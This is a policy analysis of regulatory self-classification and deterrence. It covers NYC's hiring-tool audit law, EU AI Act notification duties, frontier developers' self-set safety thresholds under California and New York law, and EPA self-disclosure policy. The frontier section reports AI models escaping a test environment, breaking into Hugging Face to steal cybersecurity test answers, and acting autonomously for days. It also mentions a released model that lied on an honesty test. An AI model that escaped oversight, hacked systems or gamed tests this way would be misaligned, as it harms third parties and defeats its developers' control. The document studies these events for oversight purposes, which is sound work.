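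However, a careful evader can also produce good evidence. The fine for circumvention depends on the provider's purpose, and negligence counts under Article 99(7) only once there is a fine to set. A company that never looks closely at how its customers use the product, or that pays a lawyer for a favourable opinion, can therefore keep the protection that Article 80 gives to honest mistakes. For the company in the example, a €5,000 legal opinion that turned a probable €300,000 fine into a correction order would raise p* from 12% to nearly 90%.

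## New York City's law on hiring tools

The EU's duties for hiring software will not apply until December 2027, but New York City has enforced a narrower law on the same kind of product since 5 July 2023. Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and there are now more than three years of evidence on what they decided.

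The law places its duties on the employer, which the EU would call the deployer, not the company that built the software. A city has power over employers within its borders but little over software companies elsewhere. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, so they have to classify a product whose code and training data they usually cannot see, and pay for an audit of it.

### "Substantially assist or replace"

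The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its rules. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by people or based on other factors.

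An employer might combine a software score with an interview and a reading of the CV. The law applies if the score counts for 50% and the interview for 30%, but the same software is outside the law if they count for 40% each, because the score no longer outweighs every other criterion. Nobody outside the company can see these weights, and many recruiters probably do not use fixed weights.

An employer can lawfully avoid the law's requirements by actually giving the score less weight, but it misclassifies its tool if it only claims to have done so while its recruiters keep picking from the top of the list. Early screening is especially hard to judge, because an employer whose recruiters read only the highest-scoring applications can say they were free to open any file.

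An employer in New York that decides the law doesn't apply to it files nothing, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging that decision. The EU's profiling rule would settle most of these cases, and a provider that claims the EU exemption leaves a record.

### The audit, the notice and the fine

An employer that accepts that the law applies must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the tool treats applicants of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The main result is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. For tools that score applicants, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

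American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 satisfies this law by publishing the figure, although it may be breaking other laws.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Applicants can ask for a different assessment, but the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it. Violations carry civil penalties of $500 to $1,500 per day. Applicants cannot sue under the law, so they depend on the department to enforce it.

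### Null compliance

Wright and colleagues made the first systematic check a few months after enforcement began. For *Null Compliance* (2024), they trained 155 students at Cornell University to search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

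The sample came mostly from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little information about shops, restaurants or warehouses. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. They also missed some documents, as the researchers obtained two more audits by writing to the employers afterwards. Other searchers had similar trouble. Fleischer-Black found results from five companies for *NYC AI Audit Law*, a legal news report from September 2023, although Wright and colleagues had already found audits from 14 employers by early August.

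Even a thorough search of employers' websites would not have shown how many were breaking the law, because employers may have no visible documents for many reasons, and only some of those reasons are violations. An employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. It may be waiting for an auditor or withholding its results. It may also send its notices by email, or have put the documents where hardly anyone will find them.

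Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a firm that shows no sign of complying is breaking the law or is outside its scope. Researchers can count the employers that comply openly, but they cannot calculate a compliance rate because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

Twenty-six employers answered the researchers' letters, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were surely right, but employers had nothing to lose by giving this answer, and the researchers had no way to check it.

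### What a $547,500 fine deters

Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum cost of ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. The actual maximum could be higher, because the law is unclear on whether violations are counted per system, per applicant or per job posting.

Suppose complying costs an employer $50,000 a year. The break-even detection probability, p*, is then $50,000 divided by $597,500, or about 8%. An agency that caught one offender in twelve each year and always imposed the maximum penalty would deter this employer.

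The department's detection rate has been far below that. It relied on complaints and received two between July 2023 and June 2025, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), a local news item on the state audit described below. If, say, 2,000 employers were using covered tools and posting nothing, one complaint a year would give each a 0.05% chance of being detected. Even if every complaint led to the maximum fine, an employer's expected fine would be about $270 a year, so ignoring the law would save it money unless complying cost less than that. To deter the employer with costs of $50,000, the fine would have to be nearly $100 million.

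Few rejected applicants are in a position to complain, because they rarely know that software was involved and cannot know how much weight the employer gave its score. Recruiters have the best evidence, but they could lose their jobs by reporting it.

Compliance also costs more than the audit itself. An employer that publishes an impact ratio below 0.8 gives the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and rejected applicants evidence they could use against it. If publication adds $1 million in expected legal costs to the $50,000 audit, p* rises from 8% to 66%. The employers with the most troubling results therefore have the strongest reason not to publish them.

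The published figures fit this prediction. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, while auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, if not most, have ratios below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then chose not to post it. Those clients had classified their tools correctly and broke the law anyway, so a clearer definition would not have helped. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

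### The 116 published audits

In a larger and longer study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published one. An industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to manage job applications, but such software may only store and sort files, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the shortfall in audits.

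The search for audits took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register of them. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared from its website before the researchers had saved a proper copy, so they had to leave it out of their data.

The audits they found were weak evidence about bias. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and audits often leave them out of the calculation. In the example above, 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men advanced. Suppose the software also rejected 20 applicants of unstated sex. If all 20 were women, the selection rate for women falls to 33% and the impact ratio from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues allowed for such missing data and showed that tools could often violate the four-fifths rule. Some audits also relied on test data instead of data on the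 employer's own applicants.

An employer can therefore satisfy the law, or appear to, without learning much about its tool. This lowers c, because an employer that expects a harmless-looking result risks little by publishing it. More employers might then publish audits, but those audits would tell applicants less.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that found the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The auditors tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's general hotline. According to DLA Piper, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One operator told a caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a summary from a consultancy that works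 on bias audits. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

The state auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits. The department had found one problem. The state auditors found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the bias auditors' independence, the data, and whether the results were properly public. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had the expertise it lacked.

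If the state auditors were right about all 17 potential violations, the department's reviewers caught about 6% of them. At that rate, even a review of every employer every year would make p only 6%, and the maximum fine would deter only employers whose compliance cost was below about $34,000 a year. The department might have cleared some of the 17 after a full investigation. On the other hand, these 32 companies had published something to check, and an employer that has wrongly decided the law does not apply to it gives a reviewer much less evidence.

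The choice of companies matters even more than the error rate. The department took the 32 from lists published by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so each had already accepted that it was covered, or had at least posted an audit. An employer could avoid this review by posting nothing. The checks therefore raised the expected cost of imperfect compliance but not of misclassification.

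A few months earlier, in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) had told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and took an "education-first approach". That approach suits employers that have misunderstood the law, but gives those that understand it and still don't comply no reason to change.

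In its reply to the auditors, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Under null compliance, there would be little such evidence however many employers were breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to route complaints properly and to ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why complaints were so few, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had identified. The measures it declined are the ones that would do most to raise p for an employer that posts nothing. The department cited limited resources, which is a fair reason, but its refusals leave misclassification nearly free of risk.

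### Whether employers changed anything

There are signs that the law changed behaviour even without fines. One of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City because of the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also described employers pulling back from AI in hiring. The 18 employers with published audits had at least paid for a test and shown the result, and five software vendors posted audits that the law did not require of them.

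Other employers seem to have changed how they describe their tools more than the tools themselves. Several of the notices that the Cornell students found told applicants that the company did not use automated decision tools, or did not rely on them alone. Not relying on a tool alone does not exempt an employer, because the law also covers a tool whose score counts for more than any other criterion. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the law did not cover the tool. This protects the employer whether or not the tool is covered, and it suggests that some firms would rather do more than the law requires than argue about the definition.

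The journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service that many employers were using a loophole by claiming that a person was involved in the decision. The written test is stricter than that, but nobody checks, so employers can avoid the law even with a weak argument.

This evidence does not show how common each response was, because there are no figures for how employers used hiring software before the law, and the 26 employers that answered the letters chose to do so and may not be typical. Even a proven fall in the use of these tools would not show that hiring had become fairer, because nobody audits the recruiters who take over the work. At most, the evidence suggests that the law changed what some cautious employers did, while most others either did not change or did so in ways nobody can observe.

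### A more aggressive department

After the audit, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026 under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), a note by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a focus that includes algorithmic decision-making. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In an autumn speech, Levine said the city's approach to AI would emphasize enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

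Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill in May 2026 to create an AI oversight office inside the department, with an online portal for complaints. The office could recommend enforcement but not impose penalties. The portal would fix the complaint-routing problem that auditors found through test calls, but it would not help applicants who don't know that software rejected them.

No fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by late November 2026, more than three years after enforcement began. In an August legal briefing, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the Comptroller's audit as the main development under the law. The department may have settled cases quietly, but a penalty does not deter other employers if they never hear about it.

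Whether the new staff will change this depends on where they look. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that the analytics division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for food delivery workers. In a wage case, investigators know who the employer is and can compare its payments with the legal minimum. For hiring tools, the department would first have to learn which employers use them and how much weight they give the scores. Levine can issue subpoenas, so the department could put those questions to a sample of large employers that have posted nothing.

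## Frontier developers who rate their own models

New York's department has to find out which employers use hiring software before it can check any of them. Regulators of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, already know whom to check, because few companies build such models and they usually announce each one. These companies still classify their own models in two ways. In the EU, a developer decides whether its model meets the criteria for "systemic risk" and must notify the European Commission if it does. A developer also decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold in its own safety framework, a published document that lists the risks the company tests for and the safeguards required at each level of risk. California has required large developers to follow their frameworks since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027.

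Outsiders can check the first decision fairly well and the second hardly at all.

### Notifying the Commission

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The AI Act regulates these models separately from high-risk systems. Article 51 puts a model in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that they do if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at 40% of its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, would pass this threshold in about 29 days.

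Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the criteria or learning that it will meet them. Companies usually know in advance because they reserve chips well before a training run, and the Commission expects them to notify it once they know they are developing such a model. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

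A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission decides whether to accept this argument, whereas a provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption for a high-risk system needs no approval. A provider can more easily misclassify a model by not notifying the Commission at all. The Commission can then designate the model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can also designate a model below the computing threshold, based on evidence such as benchmark results or the number of business users.

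Silence would be risky for a leading company because research groups such as Epoch AI estimate training computation from the number of chips, the length of training and the size of the model. Their estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more, but these errors matter only near the threshold. Computation is a poorer guide when a company trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, because the small model can be more capable than its own training run suggests.

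### The Commission's first letters

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could only hold discussions with providers for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has had sole power to enforce them under Article 88, which it exercises through the AI Office. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), test a model itself (Article 92) and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model (Article 93). Providers have a right to a hearing under Article 94. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission under Article 89, and the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

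According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law-firm briefing, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 101 allows it for negligent as well as intentional breaches, so a provider that carelessly fails to notify can be fined without proof of bad faith. The same maximum applies to a misleading answer or a refusal to let the Commission test the model.

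The unit that uses these powers has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is few people for examining such complex models, but the unit also has few companies to watch. It sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*), so it has about one official for each. A national authority checking hiring and credit software would have far fewer officials per company.

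The European Commission sent the requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright. On 1 September, Virkkunen wrote that the Commission was ready to take all steps needed to make companies meet their obligations, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

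Euractiv explains that the Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request only after sending a second one.

In October, Virkkunen confirmed that the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, names the two companies as recipients and links the requests to incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. One possible reason for doubt is that its duties fall on providers that place a model on the EU market, and developers also run unreleased models. No fine or formal proceeding against a model provider appears to be public as of early December 2026.

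### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. A High rating requires extra safeguards, and a Critical rating requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, made such promises enforceable. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework, comply with it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They can change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law also prohibits false or misleading statements about compliance, unless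 the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

Only the state's Attorney General can enforce these duties, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in immediate danger. The law bars retaliation against employees who work on these risks and report them, but it doesn't pay them for reporting. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports.

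New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's model. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act has no whistleblower protections, so employees will have to rely on general labour law.

Developers write their own thresholds under both laws, so they can also avoid safeguards lawfully by promising less. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher judges it much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic followed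 this framework and still learn little about the risk its models pose.

A developer can also decide that a threshold does not apply. In August 2025, xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular honesty test. A week later, the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the threshold was not meant for coding models. When asked about an upgraded mode of Gemini 3, Google pointed to safety tests of the earlier model. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that the upgrade was already running on the new model, though Google said it had conducted additional safety evaluations.

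### What a lenient rating is worth

A frontier developer's compliance cost c includes the sales it loses while it builds safeguards and holds back a release. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's voluntary policy, said the policy's original version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

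For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, a one-month delay to a model that would have added 6% to its sales costs about $100 million. The table gives the break-even detection probability, p*, for different costs and for the maximum penalty under each law.

| Cost of the correct rating | One violation in California ($1 million) | Repeat violation in New York ($3 million) | EU maximum ($600 million) |
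|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| $10 million | 91% | 77% | 1.6% |
| $100 million | 99% | 97% | 14% |
| $1 billion | 99.9% | 99.7% | 63% |

The state penalties could be larger if a court counted several violations, such as the missing safeguard and each misleading statement about it. But even ten violations in California would lower p* only to 91% when the cost is $100 million.

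The table also overstates the effect of detection, because it assumes that a developer that gets caught then pays the full compliance cost. But a developer that should have delayed a release has already earned the extra month's sales, and no later order takes them back. It risks only the fine, so a lenient rating is profitable whenever pF is less than c. If c is $100 million and F is $1 million, a lenient rating is profitable even when detection is certain. A developer may still fear losing customers or provoking stricter laws, and these fears probably influence its ratings more than a $1 million penalty does.

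Congress could raise or lower these sums. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that a bill by two senators would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, while a House draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. Neither has passed.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came in early February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released a coding model and published a safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*. The company chose the stricter rating for cybersecurity, treating the model as its first with High capability in that area, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

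To guard against misuse by customers, OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to divert suspicious traffic to a weaker model, according to its *Cyber Safety*. But its framework also called for safeguards against misalignment, where the model itself might deceive its developers, sabotage safety research or hide what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment, in breach of its framework and therefore of SB 53.

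*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI said this requirement did not apply, rather than claiming to have met it in full. In OpenAI's reading, a model needs the misalignment safeguards only if it combines High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said the safety report had clarified it. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in the company's tests, and that internal experts agreed.

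The dispute is therefore over how to read the framework and how to rate autonomy, not over the main facts. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear, and Gallagher reports that two other outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, agreed. OpenAI may have described its original intention accurately, but it published its clarification in the same report that relied on it. It could have amended the framework before the release and given its reasons, which SB 53 allows.

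The rating for autonomy is harder to judge from outside. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and used substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. This makes OpenAI's conclusion doubtful but does not show it was wrong, since leading a benchmark does not prove that a model has crossed a threshold OpenAI never defined precisely.

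The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has not announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since.

### The July incident and California's lawsuit

According to OpenAI, two of its models escaped from a test environment in July 2026. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just gone on sale, and the other was a stronger model still in internal testing. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High.

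*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several experts said the models appeared to have reached Critical. OpenAI did not directly answer whether they had, but said it was reviewing the incident and would publish a technical report. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, also thought the models had reached Critical, but conceded that the definition was open to argument because it refers to exploits "of all severity levels". The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI's February argument about autonomy would be hard to repeat.

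According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation.

The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of that month and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the suit alleges OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80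 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it would continue to work with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### Evidence that stays inside the company

Suppose an authority inspects 5% of the hiring or credit systems on the market and can prove 60% of the violations among them. Its detection probability, p, is 3%. It will notice nearly every frontier model, but if it can prove only one wrong rating in twenty, p is still about 5%. It could double p for hiring or credit systems by inspecting twice as many, but looking at more frontier models would barely raise p.

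An auditor can judge a hiring tool from its results, such as the share of women it rejects. A frontier developer bases its rating on tests of what the model can do, often with the usual safeguards removed, and it runs most of these tests and keeps the records. Outside evaluators also test models. They can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but if they don't find one, they may have had too little time or access. The developer normally controls access, which is presumably why the Commission asked about it.

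The California case illustrates how hard these records can be to obtain, even with a subpoena. According to the complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. This is one side's account of a continuing dispute. The complaint notes that OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after the attack began, so a developer's own records may also be incomplete.

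Employees who took part in the tests are the most likely source of evidence that a rating was wrong, and in California they have legal protection if they report it. The Commission could also run its own tests under Article 92. There is no public sign yet that it has done so.

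## Environmental self-reporting in the United States

The company that builds a frontier model holds most of the evidence about it. Factories similarly know more about their own pollution than environmental inspectors, who see a plant for a few days a year at most. American environmental law addresses this in two ways, and economists have studied how firms respond to each. Under the Clean Water Act, plants must measure their own discharges and report them to the regulator, and filing a false report is a crime. Under the EPA's Audit Policy, a firm that finds a violation, discloses it and fixes it avoids most of the penalty.

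### Compulsory reports of water pollution

A plant that discharges wastewater into a river needs a permit that limits how much of each pollutant it can release. Major plants must file discharge monitoring reports, usually monthly, showing what they released. A plant that exceeds its limit therefore reports its own violation. If every plant reports truthfully, the detection probability, p, is close to 100%.

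The Act makes a knowingly false report punishable by up to two years in prison. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* points out that employees personally bear the criminal penalties for misreporting, whereas the company pays the fines for pollution. An employee who falsifies a reading therefore risks prison to save the company money.

Shimshack and Ward tested whether mills reported their pollution accurately, using monthly reports on two standard pollutants from 217 large pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. If mills under-reported when no inspector came, their reported discharges should have been higher in months with an inspection. After allowing for the way inspectors choose mills, Shimshack and Ward found no significant difference. Missing reports did not follow high discharges or recent inspections either, so mills do not seem to have skipped reports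 to hide heavy pollution.

The test would miss a mill that actually cut its discharges for the visit, as the two economists acknowledge. Mills could have done this because inspectors had to discuss the inspection plan with management beforehand.

This design also depends on the regulator knowing which plants have permits. A factory that discharges without one files no reports, much like a New York employer that decides the hiring law does not cover it. The threat of prison keeps reports honest among firms that accept they are regulated, but it does not help the regulator find the firms that don't.

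### The Audit Policy

The EPA began to encourage firms to audit themselves in the 1980s, and in December 1995 it added a reward. Its civil penalties generally have two parts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one that recovers what the firm saved by not complying. Under EPA rules, a firm that comes forward escapes the whole of the first part if it meets nine conditions:

1. It found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system.
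2. It was not carrying out a check that the law required.
3. It tells the agency in writing within 21 days of the discovery.
4. It comes forward before a regulator would probably have found the violation anyway.
5. It corrects the violation, in most cases within 60 days of the discovery.
6. It takes steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. It has not had the same or a closely related violation at that facility in the past three years, or a pattern of them across its facilities in the past five.
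8. The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an order or a consent agreement.
9. It cooperates with the agency.

A firm that meets every condition except the first still gets a 75% reduction. The agency also agrees not to recommend criminal prosecution of firms that meet the other conditions and act in good faith.

The 21 days begin when any officer, employee or agent has reasonable grounds to believe that a violation may have occurred, so a company cannot delay the deadline by leaving a junior engineer's warning unread. The second condition separates the two designs. A mill whose compulsory monthly report shows too much pollution gets no leniency for the violation, because the law required the mill to monitor its pollution.

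Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, explains that the agency kept the right to recover a firm's savings because otherwise the firm could skip its wastewater tests for several months, confess, and be better off than if it had done them. However, the agency had tried to recover the savings in less than 1% of more than 10,500 disclosures, according to *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations*, a briefing by the law firm Winston & Strawn. A firm that complies late and confesses therefore usually keeps what it saved by waiting, although the rule against repeat violations limits how often it can do this.

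EPA has changed the policy several times, mostly to make disclosure easier. In 2000 it extended the disclosure deadline from 10 days to 21. In 2008 it added terms for new owners who want to clear up violations that began before they bought a facility. By 2015 it was struggling to resolve its many disclosures promptly, and it opened an online portal, eDisclosure, that processes routine cases automatically. According to the National Law Review, the portal resolves the simplest cases, mainly late or missing chemical reports that the firm found through a systematic check, by issuing a notice that there is no civil penalty, provided the disclosure is complete and accurate; for the rest, it sends a letter of acknowledgement, and EPA decides on penalties later. In 2021 EPA replaced its earlier guidance with a single set of answers to common questions.

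Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, or about 1,100 a year, according to the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor. The EPA refused leniency because of serious harm or danger in fewer than a dozen cases. The law firm Winston & Strawn put the number of disclosures through the EPA's portal at about 545 a year, 75% more than when the portal launched. The two annual figures are compatible because a company can disclose for many facilities at once. In 2001, for example, 431 disclosures covered at least 1,158 facilities, roughly one in a thousand of the 1.1 million that the EPA then regulated.

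### Most disclosures are about paperwork

Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations that firms disclosed between 1994 and 1999 with those that regulators found. According to Stafford's summary of their results, more than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping, and the typical one was minor. The pattern has continued on the portal, where over half of disclosures involve the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires firms to report the hazardous chemicals they keep or release.

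The break-even formula predicts this. If filing a forgotten form costs a firm $2,000 and the fine for not filing it is $50,000, the break-even detection probability, p*, is about 4%, so the firm gains by coming forward even if the risk of being caught is low. If a factory lacks pollution-control equipment that would cost $1 million and the fine is $500,000, p* is 67%. Even with a full pardon, the factory gains by staying silent unless it thinks the agency has at least a two-in-three chance of finding out.

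Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) gives other reasons for firms not to report violations. The policy does not waive the part of the fine that recovers what a firm saved by not complying, which is largest for the most expensive violations, and firms could not be sure how the agency would treat criminal cases. Audits may also be better at finding a missing form than a leaking pipe.

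Paperwork violations can be harmful, since firefighters rely on reports of stored chemicals. Misclassifying an AI system would also look like a paperwork violation, because the provider is missing a registration or a technical file. But a provider that discloses the misclassification has to take on all the duties that come with a high-risk system. Its burden is therefore closer to that of the factory without the equipment, and the popularity of the Audit Policy for late forms is weak evidence of whether such a provider would use something similar.

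Undisclosed violations are harder to assess. Stafford matched 325 of the facilities that disclosed in 2001 to a list of about 631,000 facilities subject to hazardous-waste rules. Inspectors visited about 3% of the listed facilities that year and found violations at roughly a third of those. If a third of all the facilities were in violation, about one violator in 650 came forward. Inspectors tend to choose facilities they already suspect, so the true share in violation was probably lower. Even if it was only 5%, about one violator in 100 came forward. Some of the 325 facilities disclosed violations of other environmental rules, so the proportion that disclosed hazardous-waste violations is smaller still.

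### Why firms come forward

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel built a data set on the Audit Policy to study how enforcement affects disclosure. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently been inspected or faced enforcement action. This fits the argument that leniency works only if violators think they are likely enough to be caught.

In Stafford's data on hazardous waste, a typical facility with at least one detected violation in the previous five years had a 0.22% chance of disclosing a violation in 2001, compared with 0.01% for a typical facility with a clean record. Facilities that inspectors had not visited for five years were also less likely to disclose. Laws in some states that protect self-disclosers from civil penalties roughly doubled the chance for a typical facility, from about 0.02% to 0.04%, but that is only about two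 more facilities in every 10,000.

Deterrence may not explain all of the link between inspections and disclosure. Inspectors go to facilities with problems, and such facilities have more to disclose. An inspection can also teach managers what the rules require, so that they disclose a mistake they hadn't known about. For an authority that wants more disclosures, it makes little difference whether inspections deter or teach, since they would help either way. The difference matters more for a law that relies on leniency alone, because leniency would neither teach managers the rules nor threaten them with getting caught.

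Through its Compliance Incentive Programs, the EPA also encourages all facilities in a particular region or industry to recheck their compliance with a specific rule, and to disclose and correct any violations they find. An AI authority could do the same with all providers of hiring software. Even firms that do not expect an inspection would then know that the authority is interested in their sector.

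Changes in enforcement could therefore matter more than changes in the policy's terms. According to *Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy* (2025), a law-firm briefing, the agency has recently shifted its emphasis from enforcement toward self-disclosure. If it also conducts fewer inspections, the studies from the 2000s suggest that firms with serious violations will make fewer disclosures.

### Whether disclosers clean up

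A firm that reports its own failure to file a form may be no cleaner a year later. Toffel and Short (2008), in the working paper *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, checked this for facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Because disclosers differ from other facilities, they compared each one with facilities in the same industry that had identical numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before the disclosure. They followed 688 disclosers and about 19,300 matched facilities from two years before the disclosure to five years after.

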